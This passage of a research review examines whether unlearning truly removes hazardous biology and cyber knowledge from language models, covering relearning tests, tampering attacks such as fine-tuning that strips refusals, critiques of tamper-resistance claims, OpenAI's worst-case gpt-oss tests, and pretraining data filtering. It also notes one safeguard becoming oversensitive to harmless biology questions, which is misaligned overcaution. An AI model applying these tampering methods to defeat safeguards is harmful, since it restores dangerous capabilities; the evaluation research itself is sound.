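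For the birthdays, only RMU still had a high recovery rate, while the other two methods were below 35%. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% on V. If the original model answered nearly every birthday question, a recovery rate below 35% would mean that retraining recovered little or nothing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which unlearning can reverse. Many unlearning benchmarks, including TOFU, fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove them, so they may make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

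An earlier version of the birthday set accidentally contained a few duplicate names with different birth years, and in that version retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer's question, Deeb and Roger found and fixed the error, which changed the conclusion for two of the three methods. Anyone building such a test should check the facts for overlap and run the never-taught control.

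### Working out a recovery rate

Suppose the original model scores 66% on V after retraining and the unlearned model scores 60%. The recovery rate is 0.60 ÷ 0.66 = 0.91. But a model that knows nothing gets 25% by guessing, which would give a recovery rate of 0.38. To correct for this, subtract the guessing score from both accuracies:

(0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (0.66 − 0.25) = 0.85.

With this correction, a guessing model scores 0 and a fully recovered one scores 1. Deeb and Roger don't make it, so their figures aren't the share of knowledge recovered. The correction makes little difference in this example but a large one for removal methods that work well.

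The two runs give 314 test answers, so the 95% margin of error on each accuracy is at most 1.96 × √(1 ÷ (4 × 314)), or about 5.5 points. The ratio is less certain. If the two errors were independent, the corrected rate of 0.85 could be anywhere from about 0.68 to just over 1. The real range is probably narrower because both models answer the same questions. Deeb and Roger also report the best result over six learning rates and six passes through the data. This is reasonable for an attacker, but it raises scores slightly, which may partly explain why the never-taught model reached 31.2% on the birthdays.

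Subtracting 25% can also be too little. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without the relevant biology still scored about 40% on the WMDP biology questions. With 40% as the baseline, the corrected rate in the example falls to 20 ÷ 26 = 0.77. Measuring the baseline is better than assuming it, when the developer can do so.

In 2026, Xiao and colleagues repeated the split test with newer methods. The table gives their results on *Years* for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 68.4% before unlearning. They don't report the original model's score after retraining, so the recovery rates here use 68.4% as the denominator instead and may be slightly too high.

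| Method | Accuracy before → after retraining (%) | Raw recovery rate | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0 → 64.3 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| MLP breaking | 27.0 → 51.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 32.7 → 39.4 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 30.9 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

RMU does as badly as it did in 2024. For the best method, nearly half the knowledge appears to have returned based on the raw rate, but about a seventh based on the corrected rate. Xiao and colleagues tested only models close in size to the one Deeb and Roger used, so we can learn little from the results about whether recovery is easier or harder in much larger models.

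Some researchers report the gain in accuracy instead of a ratio. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), for example, defines recovery as accuracy after retraining minus accuracy just before it. For a safety case, the accuracy that the attacker reaches matters more than this gain, which can be small because the unlearning was weak. If a method lowers accuracy only from 66% to 58% and retraining raises it to 60%, the gain is 2 points, though nearly all the knowledge survived. Ranking methods by gain can also favor the one that leaves the attacker with higher accuracy. In Xiao and colleagues' computer security test, retraining raised accuracy by 11.6 points after RMU with CIR and MCU and by 17.0 points after MLP breaking with CIR, but final accuracy was higher with the first method (43.3%, compared with 37.2%).

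### When the split test misses surviving knowledge

After a model is retrained on some of the removed facts (T), a high score on the others (V) is good evidence that knowledge of V survived removal, provided that the facts in T and V are independent. A low score is weaker evidence of removal, because retraining on T may fail to recover knowledge of V that is still in the model.

Suppose unlearning hides 785 facts behind one shared suppressor. Retraining on 628 of them weakens the suppressor, so the other 157 come back too. If unlearning had instead created a separate suppressor for each fact, in a different part of the network, the same retraining could disable 628 suppressors and leave the other 157 intact. The model would then fail on those 157 facts even though they were all still in its weights. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limitation of the test.

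They tested a related case by building a model that was known to still hold the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The model had to keep other people's birthdays, which pushed it to hide facts person by person. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T quickly brought it back to 83%. So the test can detect selective hiding. But all the hiding was in the same group of layers and may have used shared components, so this result doesn't rule out the harder case.

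This limitation may matter more for newer methods. Xiao and colleagues say that the dominant directions in a model's activations carry what many examples have in common, while the minor directions carry what is specific to each example. MCU works in the minor directions, so its low scores on V might mean either that the facts are gone or that the method hides them in ways that training on other facts doesn't undo. The same doubt applies to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), where retraining a model on part of the forget set recovered little beyond that part. Such results still support a claim that a model can resist an attacker who has only some of the facts.

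Skills are a bigger problem than facts. Facts about birthdays can be independent, but practice on one programming task helps with others, so nobody can divide coding ability into a T and a V that share nothing. When Deeb and Roger built WMDP-Deduped, they removed questions that tested skills, such as working out which inputs make a piece of code return a given value. They kept fewer than a quarter of the biology and computer security questions, although their strict filter had removed most of the others by mistake. A safety case about cyberattacks depends heavily on skills, and the split test offers little evidence about them.

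Deeb and Roger add that safety may not require removal, because a developer could in principle show that the information is too hard to reach. But they note that testers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks.

### Recovery from harmless text

In the split test, the attacker already has some of the removed facts. A fine-tuning service might catch those facts through screening, so it also matters whether training on harmless text can bring the knowledge back.

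Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this on Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which they used to train the model to refuse questions on the same subjects. The table shows percentage accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

| Protection | Before retraining | After 10 retain-set examples | After 5 forget-set examples |
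|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 47.4 |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 57.3 |

With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully. RMU did worse than refusal training here, though it was meant to protect better. Ten examples could hardly teach the answers to over a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived. Łucki and colleagues also recovered 64.7% from the RMU model without training, by removing one direction from the activations at each layer. A few averaged directions are also unlikely to contain the missing answers.

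"Harmless" text varies widely, however. A retain set of general biology, for instance, is much closer to virology than most customers' data would be. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on maths and sentiment tasks, its accuracy on the removed knowledge stayed near chance. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) likewise reports full recovery from a few samples related to the forget set and none from unrelated samples. The models and methods differ, but the contrast suggests that recovery depends on the kind of text.

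In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues chose 15 WMDP questions, collected public articles on the same topics, and had a language model use them to write general passages that didn't answer any of the test questions. GPT-4 then scored a model's free-form answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale of 1 to 10. In one test on Zephyr-7B, the original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.67, and retraining on the passages raised it to 5.2. When the model was unlearned with NPO instead, its score was 1 before retraining and 5.08 after.

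A small experiment suggests that retraining can restore a fact the retraining text doesn't contain, if the model strongly associates that text with the fact. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn the lists. They retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model then produced "Mark" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, but in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them.

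The WMDP scores may overstate how much hazardous knowledge came back. The judge rated how well each answer addressed the question, and gradient ascent often leaves a model unable to write sensible text about anything. Training on almost any fluent text could then raise the score. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found a case like this with the same model and method. Retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten questions by 17 points, but it also raised general accuracy from 26% to 55%, so much of the apparent recovery was the model regaining general ability. Testers should measure general ability before and after retraining, and treat a large rise as a warning that the scores may overstate the recovered knowledge.

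### Sentence structure and topic

Hu and colleagues' explanation implies that retraining on text about a closer topic should restore more of the removed knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that grades retraining text by its relevance to the removed material, appeared to confirm this. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute it in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, pointing out that the benchmark's sets of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more updates to the weights. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter questions, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as passages about Harry.

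They then used TOFU's invented authors to separate the effect of topic from that of sentence structure. They made a model unlearn ten authors and tested whether it could still name them when given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, and the other contained the same kind of question as the test ("What is the full name of the author born in…") about different authors.

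In one set of results, 23 steps of training on the same-topic questions recovered none of the names, while 23 steps on the same-form questions recovered 80%. As a control, Yoon and colleagues retrained a model that had never been trained on the ten authors. Neither set of questions recovered any names from it at any point, so the retraining text can't have supplied them. There was only about one target question per author, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern held for three unlearning methods.

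Their explanation is that unlearning suppresses the repeated wording more than the name itself. When they gave an unlearned model the answer up to the point where the name belonged, it supplied the right name about 90% of the time. Training on other authors restores that wording, which leads the model to produce the name again.

The researchers found a similar pattern outside TOFU. On ten Harry Potter questions, retraining on passages that contained at least part of the answer to five of them had little effect, while retraining on trivia about other fictional worlds, which contained none of the answers, strongly restored the knowledge. For WMDP, the researchers took a passage about an enzyme from the forget set and replaced the key terms with nonsense, keeping the sentences otherwise intact. About 24 steps of training on this text nearly restored the original performance. Text that imitated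 the test questions restored less, so the effect depended on resemblance to the text used for unlearning. This check used only five questions. It also doesn't fully separate the effects of grammar and vocabulary, because the nonsense version kept the enzyme's name and much of the original wording.

Sentence structure probably doesn't fully explain why the knowledge returns, because most of it still came back when Deeb and Roger unlearned from ordinary sentences and retrained with multiple-choice questions. The finding is still a problem for providers of fine-tuning services, because a filter for dangerous topics would let through text of the same form about harmless topics.

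Yoon and colleagues suggest rewriting the forget set in many different forms before unlearning. In their TOFU test, after 50 steps of unlearning on the varied set, retraining on same-form text brought back none of the names. The model also kept more of its knowledge about the other authors. Varying the forget set takes little enough extra work to be worth doing with any method that trains on one, although the test covers only one way of getting the names back. Other recent papers also report progress against recovery from harmless text. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that knowledge removed with its method did not return after retraining on the retain set, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports reduced recovery from both harmful and harmless data in a 3-billion-parameter model.

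### Choosing a control

A tester can measure what survived unlearning by retraining a never-taught model on the same text for the same number of steps:

head start = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining − accuracy of the never-taught model after the same retraining.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) measures leakage by comparison with such a model, but for databases of linked facts, not language models. If the difference is zero at every budget the tester tries, this supports the claim that the attacker has no head start.

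Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show why the control matters in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on between 100 and 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, though it had never seen those facts. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. Each author has ten questions, so some of the gain may also come from authors who appear in both the training and test questions. Without this control, a tester could easily mistake the gain for knowledge that survived unlearning.

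They also found that the scoring method can change the conclusion. After retraining, unlearned models regained most of their WMDP biology accuracy when the tester compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but less of it when the tester compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after NPO. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with RMU, which was easy to reverse on multiple-choice questions but not when the model had to complete sentences.

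| Retraining text | Comparison needed | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Other removed facts (T) | The original model and a never-taught model, both retrained on T | Overlap between T and V, and gains from learning the format |
| Public text on the subject | A never-taught model retrained on the same text | Answers that the text teaches or makes easy to deduce |
| Harmless text on other subjects | A never-taught model retrained the same way, plus general ability before and after | Better test-taking, and repair of a damaged model |
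| Same-form text about other people or things | A never-taught model retrained on the same text | Guesses based on patterns in the questions |

It is easy to get a model that was never taught a fact if the fact is invented, so many of these experiments use invented facts. But in Deeb and Roger's results, the facts that two of the three methods seemed to remove were those added by fine-tuning. For virology learned in pretraining, the control has to be a comparable model pretrained without virology, which costs as much as training a new model. Developers who can't afford one could take a published pair of models that differ only in whether the subject was filtered out of the training data, and apply their unlearning method to the unfiltered model. This would show how well the method works on that pair, but they would still have to argue that it works equally well on their own model.

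## Using tampering attacks in capability evaluations

Retraining with the right controls shows how much knowledge survived unlearning. Someone judging a safety case also needs to know the most an attacker could get out of the model, whether by recovering old knowledge or by teaching it more. Evaluators usually try many prompts and record the most harmful output they find. This shows only that the model is at least that capable, because a more effective prompt may exist and nobody can try them all. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) notes that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

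One proposal is to follow safety engineering practice and test a model under at least as much stress as it will meet in use. Engineers, for example, design buildings to bear several times the expected load. For a closed model, the extra load is a tampering attack, in which the tester changes the model's weights or activations as well as its prompt. Open-weight models already face this load in use, because anyone who downloads one can tamper with it.

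Tampering may be a harsher test than prompting, because a prompt can influence the answer only through the activations it produces. A tester who sets the activations directly could in principle imitate any prompt and also reach states that no prompt produces. But attacks can't be ranked on a single scale, as loads on a beam can, so passing a tampering test doesn't guarantee that a model will resist every prompt. Real tampering attacks make small changes or run for a few steps, and a model might withstand them but still reveal hazardous knowledge in response to a clever prompt. Evaluators have to measure how often this happens.

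### Eleven attacks on eight methods

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. The methods were gradient difference, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, ELM, circuit breaking (representation rerouting), TAR, RepNoise (which pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise) and PB&J (which projects activations to hurt performance on the forget set). They saved eight checkpoints of each method, from light to heavy unlearning, and added a TAR model that the method's inventors had published, for 65 models in all.

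Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, four through automated search and one with a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its input embeddings or inner activations, pruning 15% of its weights, or fine-tuning it in one of three ways. Each attack had to use a single change that worked across all the questions. This makes the results easier to interpret than those of REBEL, whose question-by-question search could succeed by luck.

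The table gives results for each method's best checkpoint, with accuracy on the WMDP biology questions in percent. MT-Bench scores, measured before any attack, rate the quality of free-form answers out of 10.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
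| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Five prompt attacks changed the Rerouting model's accuracy by only 2 points, so an evaluator could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering raised its accuracy to 66%. Guessing scores 25% and the original model scored 70%, so the tampered model had (66 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 91% of the original's above-chance accuracy. The figure for RMU is 71%. Using O'Brien and colleagues' 40% baseline instead of 25% would lower both figures, but they would still be over half.

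Some of the fine-tuning attacks used papers from the forget set, which could have taught the models some hazardous knowledge. That can't explain the quickest result, in which a single training step on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, on at most 128 examples, but their appendix lists runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples. Even the longer runs needed far less computation than the automated searches for a prompt.

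TAR was the only method to resist the attacks, but it badly damaged the model's ability to write. The resulting model scored 1.2 on MT-Bench, against 7.8 for the original, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled with basic fluency. Gradient difference did about as much damage and gave no protection, so the damage alone doesn't explain TAR's resistance. But a developer couldn't release a model in that state, and the result doesn't show that a version of TAR that kept the model fluent would still resist the attacks.

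### What tampering can reveal about closed models

Tampering is useful for testing closed models too, because developers have to consider prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues treated their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for these. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. One kind trained all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which uses less compute and trains only small added matrices.

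They then tried prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had developed privately and that most of the research team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these attacks on 60 of the 65 models. This is the better of the two tests because the researchers could not have chosen their tampering attacks to suit it.

A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract. It is only an estimate, as the five exceptions show. The 65 models are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because each was made by applying one of eight methods, at different strengths, to the same base model.

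Fine-tuning on biology papers was much less useful for predicting *which* models would give way to prompts. Milder tampering was a better predictor, as models that recovered a lot after embedding or activation changes, pruning, or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also tended to be vulnerable to prompts. With the institute's private attacks, only pruning and the Wikipedia fine-tuning still showed a clear relationship. When a statistical prediction of the worst prompt attack used four attacks as inputs, adding tampering results modestly raised its correlation with the truth, from 0.77 to 0.83.

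Che and colleagues also examined how much the eleven attacks had in common. They used principal component analysis to find a few patterns that could reproduce most of the accuracy gains across 65 models, giving more weight to the models that had unlearned best. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. An evaluator can probably learn most of what the full set would reveal from a handful of attacks from different families. The most important pattern separated LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology text from the other attacks, so a handful made up only of prompts would miss it.

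There are two reasons for caution besides the single base model. First, as Che and colleagues acknowledge, prompts and fine-tuning may bring out knowledge by different mechanisms, in which case a method could block one without affecting the other. Second, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP did little to predict the models' scores on a separate set of biology questions from the institute, once they had allowed for each model's ordinary WMDP score. A developer who uses tampering to anticipate unfamiliar attacks may therefore still learn little about how a model will perform on unfamiliar tasks.

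For a closed model, a bad result is also harder to act on than a good one. If fine-tuning recovers no hazardous knowledge, that is strong evidence that prompts won't either. But prompts may still fail to recover knowledge even when fine-tuning recovers a lot of it, as with rerouting, and the developer could reasonably argue that the model is safe behind an interface as long as the weights stay secure.

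### How a weak attack flatters a defence

Tampering with a model, like prompting it, gives only a lower bound on its capabilities, because a stronger attack may exist than the best one found. Developers of defences also have an incentive to stop searching early. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, two safeguards whose developers had claimed they would survive fine-tuning. The re-examination used only the kinds of attack that the original papers said the safeguards could withstand.

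Chance strongly affected whether the attacks succeeded. The original code used the training examples in the same order every time, so each attack had only one possible outcome. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. TAR's developers had reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third raised WMDP biology accuracy to about 45%. With shuffling, the best of the five runs passed 60% for all three attacks, close to the level before unlearning. The published results were within the range that Qi and colleagues obtained, so nothing suggests they were misreported, but an attacker whose first run failed would try again.

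Small changes to the training software and the learning rate schedule made the attacks even more reliable. Qi and colleagues traced this to the first few steps of fine-tuning, when TAR made training unstable and the resulting large updates seemed to wreck the model. A schedule that began with lower learning rates avoided most of the instability. So TAR's protection may have depended on instability that ordinary good practice prevents, and had little to do with whether the model still had the knowledge. Fine-tuning on the retain set also largely restored the knowledge.

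Even the score before any attack was unreliable. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology with the standard question format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its whole reply, it scored above 45%. A later version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Averaging results across attacks can also hide a failure. The TAR paper tested its method against 28 "adversaries" and reported the average. For biology, 20 of these used the same fine-tuning approach and dataset with different settings. Suppose that 27 attacks leave a model at 25% and one restores it to 65%. The average is 26%, which looks like success, but an attacker needs only the one that works. Qi and colleagues note that the TAR paper did report that LoRA largely broke the safeguard, but didn't give this much weight in its claims.

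Those claims have since become more modest. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, called it the first method found robust in the paper's own red-teaming, and Qi and colleagues report a claim that it resisted tampering for up to 5,000 steps. A later version of the abstract refers to "hundreds of steps". Qi and colleagues suggest modelling such limited claims on the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to a buyer even though it does not cover longer attacks.

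### Searching harder and training longer

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a standard set of tests that assumes a more persistent attacker. They tested 21 open-weight models with nine tampering attacks, using a program to try 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. Every model, including five that other researchers had hardened, scored 0.74 or higher under at least one attack.

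How much a clean result shows depends heavily on the number of trials. Suppose each independent attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a defence. The chance that at least one succeeds is 23% with five attempts and 87% with 40. If five attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 45% (at the 95% confidence level). After 40 failures, it could be at most about 7%. A guided search like the one in TamperBench should do better than independent attempts, so these figures are only a rough guide.

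Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search sometimes produced a model that agreed to everything but could do very little. When they searched only for the highest harm score under full fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) also warns that a text classifier used to detect harm can wrongly flag repetitive or garbled text from a broken model.

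The limit may be too strict for hazardous knowledge, though. An attacker who wants a few facts about a pathogen could accept a model that has become bad at maths and use another model for everything else. Hossain and colleagues describe the limit as a practical safeguard, not a requirement for every successful attack. An evaluator could report the best result both with and without the limit.

TamperBench also shows that how strong a defence looks depends heavily on the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster, which trains a model against a simulated harmful update, to resist a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, the score was still 0.82 or higher for every version of the defences they had tuned. A developer who reported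 only the first result would make the defence look much stronger than one who reported both.

These experiments test whether a model refuses rather than whether it lacks hazardous knowledge, which Hossain and colleagues list as a limitation. The failure of all 21 models is therefore weak evidence about knowledge removal. The search procedure would work just as well with a knowledge test in place of StrongREJECT. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in a smaller trial, two models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with.

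An attacker can also train for longer instead of trying more settings. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen recent defences against malicious fine-tuning and found that each is designed for a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes to the weights or trains for a few steps. They applied six of the defences to four models and ran the same attack at three learning rates, for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. One of the six was an unlearning method, NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which they retargeted from biology to harmful replies.

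All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with, and the average rise in StrongREJECT was 0.37. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harm low on the Zephyr model throughout, and in some runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. Like TamperBench, this study measured compliance rather than knowledge.

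Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make tampering laborious. If that is right, evaluators should report a tampering test as a curve of the attacker's success against the number of training steps, rather than as a pass or fail. Zloczower and colleagues use a check from earlier research on adversarial attacks to tell whether the evaluator stopped too early. They double the length of the attack and see whether it does better.

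### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have been slow to test them with tampering attacks before release. Che and colleagues found no report of tampering in Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly evaluating what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

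OpenAI used tampering attacks to evaluate its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They tested whether this attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability under OpenAI's own risk framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

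They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly zero. For biology, they continued the training with a web browser and specialist data, including the WMDP questions themselves and laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained on 264 hacking puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for testing.

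Training on WMDP is reasonable here because Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what an attacker could end up with, and an attacker has no reason to care whether the model already had the knowledge. The same training would spoil a test of whether knowledge had been removed.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run further tests, in which the two models did about equally well on average. Much of the gain from fine-tuning came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3 on the professional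 puzzles, and neither model could break into a simulated network without hints. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models that were already available. They found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biology capabilities of existing open models, but on most tests at least one of them scored about as well. They did not fine-tune the other models. This flaw strengthens their conclusion, because fine-tuning would probably have raised those models' scores and made gpt-oss look like less of an advance. A more serious worry, which they also raise, is that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the last.

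The comparison with o3 supports the conclusion only if o3 was below High, and outsiders can't check this. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method for OpenAI and asked for clear criteria for the High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR judged that this only partly addressed its recommendation, which was one of six it had marked as urgent.

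METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. The review led to some substantial changes, such as new training data on debugging protocols, the skill where the model was furthest behind human experts. But its scope was narrow. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-resourced groups, such as a biology company that might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and then publish the result for others to build on. The reviewers did not repeat the experiments. In a post about external testing, OpenAI says it chose a review of its methods because the fine-tuning took so many resources.

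Wallace and colleagues did not try an obvious attack, which was to train the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. This is the study's most important gap for a safety case based on missing knowledge, and they acknowledge that the attack might have produced further gains. Their reinforcement learning was better suited to drawing out skills the model already had than to supplying missing facts. The study is therefore decent evidence about what a well-funded attacker could get by drawing out and sharpening what gpt-oss already knew in 2025, but much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to supply the knowledge it lacked. OpenAI says in its model card that its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds.

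### What an evaluation should report

A reader can't judge a tampering result without at least four pieces of information:

- *The attack budget.* The evaluator should state the data, computing power and skill assumed. Results at several budgets are better than one, and the longest attack should run until more training stops helping.
- *The search effort.* The evaluator should say how many kinds of attack, settings and random seeds they tried, and give the attacker's best result as well as any average. With many trials, the best score is partly luck, so it helps to choose the winning attack on one set of questions and measure it on another.
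- *The control model.* The original model should go through the same attacks and the same search, and so should a comparable model that never learned the subject.
- *Utility after the attack.* General ability should include free-form writing and not just multiple-choice exams. The evaluator should fix the largest acceptable loss before the search begins, and also report the best attack that exceeds it.

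A report on a tampering evaluation might read as follows, with invented numbers. In 40 trials of each of three attacks, with up to 10,000 training steps on public virology papers, the unlearned model scored at most 44% on the test questions. A model that had never learned virology reached 43% under the same attacks, and the original model reached 66%. The most successful attack lowered the unlearned model's score on a general exam by 2 points and had no measurable effect on its writing. A regulator could use this report the way a buyer uses the rating on a safe, and would know to ask for another test if attackers could soon run 100,000 steps.

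## Filtering the training data instead

In the retraining and tampering tests, the control was a model that never learned the hazardous subject. A developer can also try to build and release such a model through data filtering, which means removing hazardous documents from the training data before pretraining begins.

Filtering the training data should avoid the problem of redundant storage. Unlearning can fail when the developer misses a copy of the knowledge in the network, but a model trained on filtered data never forms those copies. It also has no suppressor for an attacker to weaken. The developer still has to search for hazardous text, but people and programs can read text far more easily than they can read a network.

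Training data can also repeat a fact many times, though. Suppose 100 documents state a fact and a filter has an independent 98% chance of catching each one. The filter has about a 13% chance of catching them all, and on average it misses two. A missed document probably does less harm than a missed copy in the network, because the copy already holds the fact, while a model may have to read a fact many times to learn it. Developers have to find out by experiment how many missed documents they can tolerate, and the number may shrink as models learn from fewer examples.

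### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues filtered more than 400 million documents in two stages. For the first, they had a language model pick out specialised terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP forget set for biology. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks.

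The second stage was a small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Most hazardous examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other formats. They removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous.

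They compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter used the word list alone and removed every document containing two or more of its terms. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part with more scientific text. The weak filter was the same in the main part, but in the final part the classifier could approve documents that the word list had flagged, so it removed 4.96%. Making the word list and classifier and running both stages on all the data would have added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model.

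### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To give the filtered models as many tokens as the unfiltered one, they replaced the text they had removed or repeated some of the rest. The models had the same design and training settings, so differences between them should come from the data. The table gives accuracy in percent on the two repaired versions of the WMDP biology questions described earlier.

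| Training data | 868 multiple-choice questions | 1,076 questions with options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored at about chance when the options were hidden, but on the multiple-choice questions they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. General ability barely changed, and the model trained with the weak filter scored slightly higher on average than the unfiltered one.

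A filtered model might also score badly because the filter had removed biology exams and left it unfamiliar with the format. To check, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, so the gap stayed about the same.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the unfiltered model didn't know much biology. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 65% on the same 868 questions. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a model people would want to use.

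### How much resistance the attacker meets

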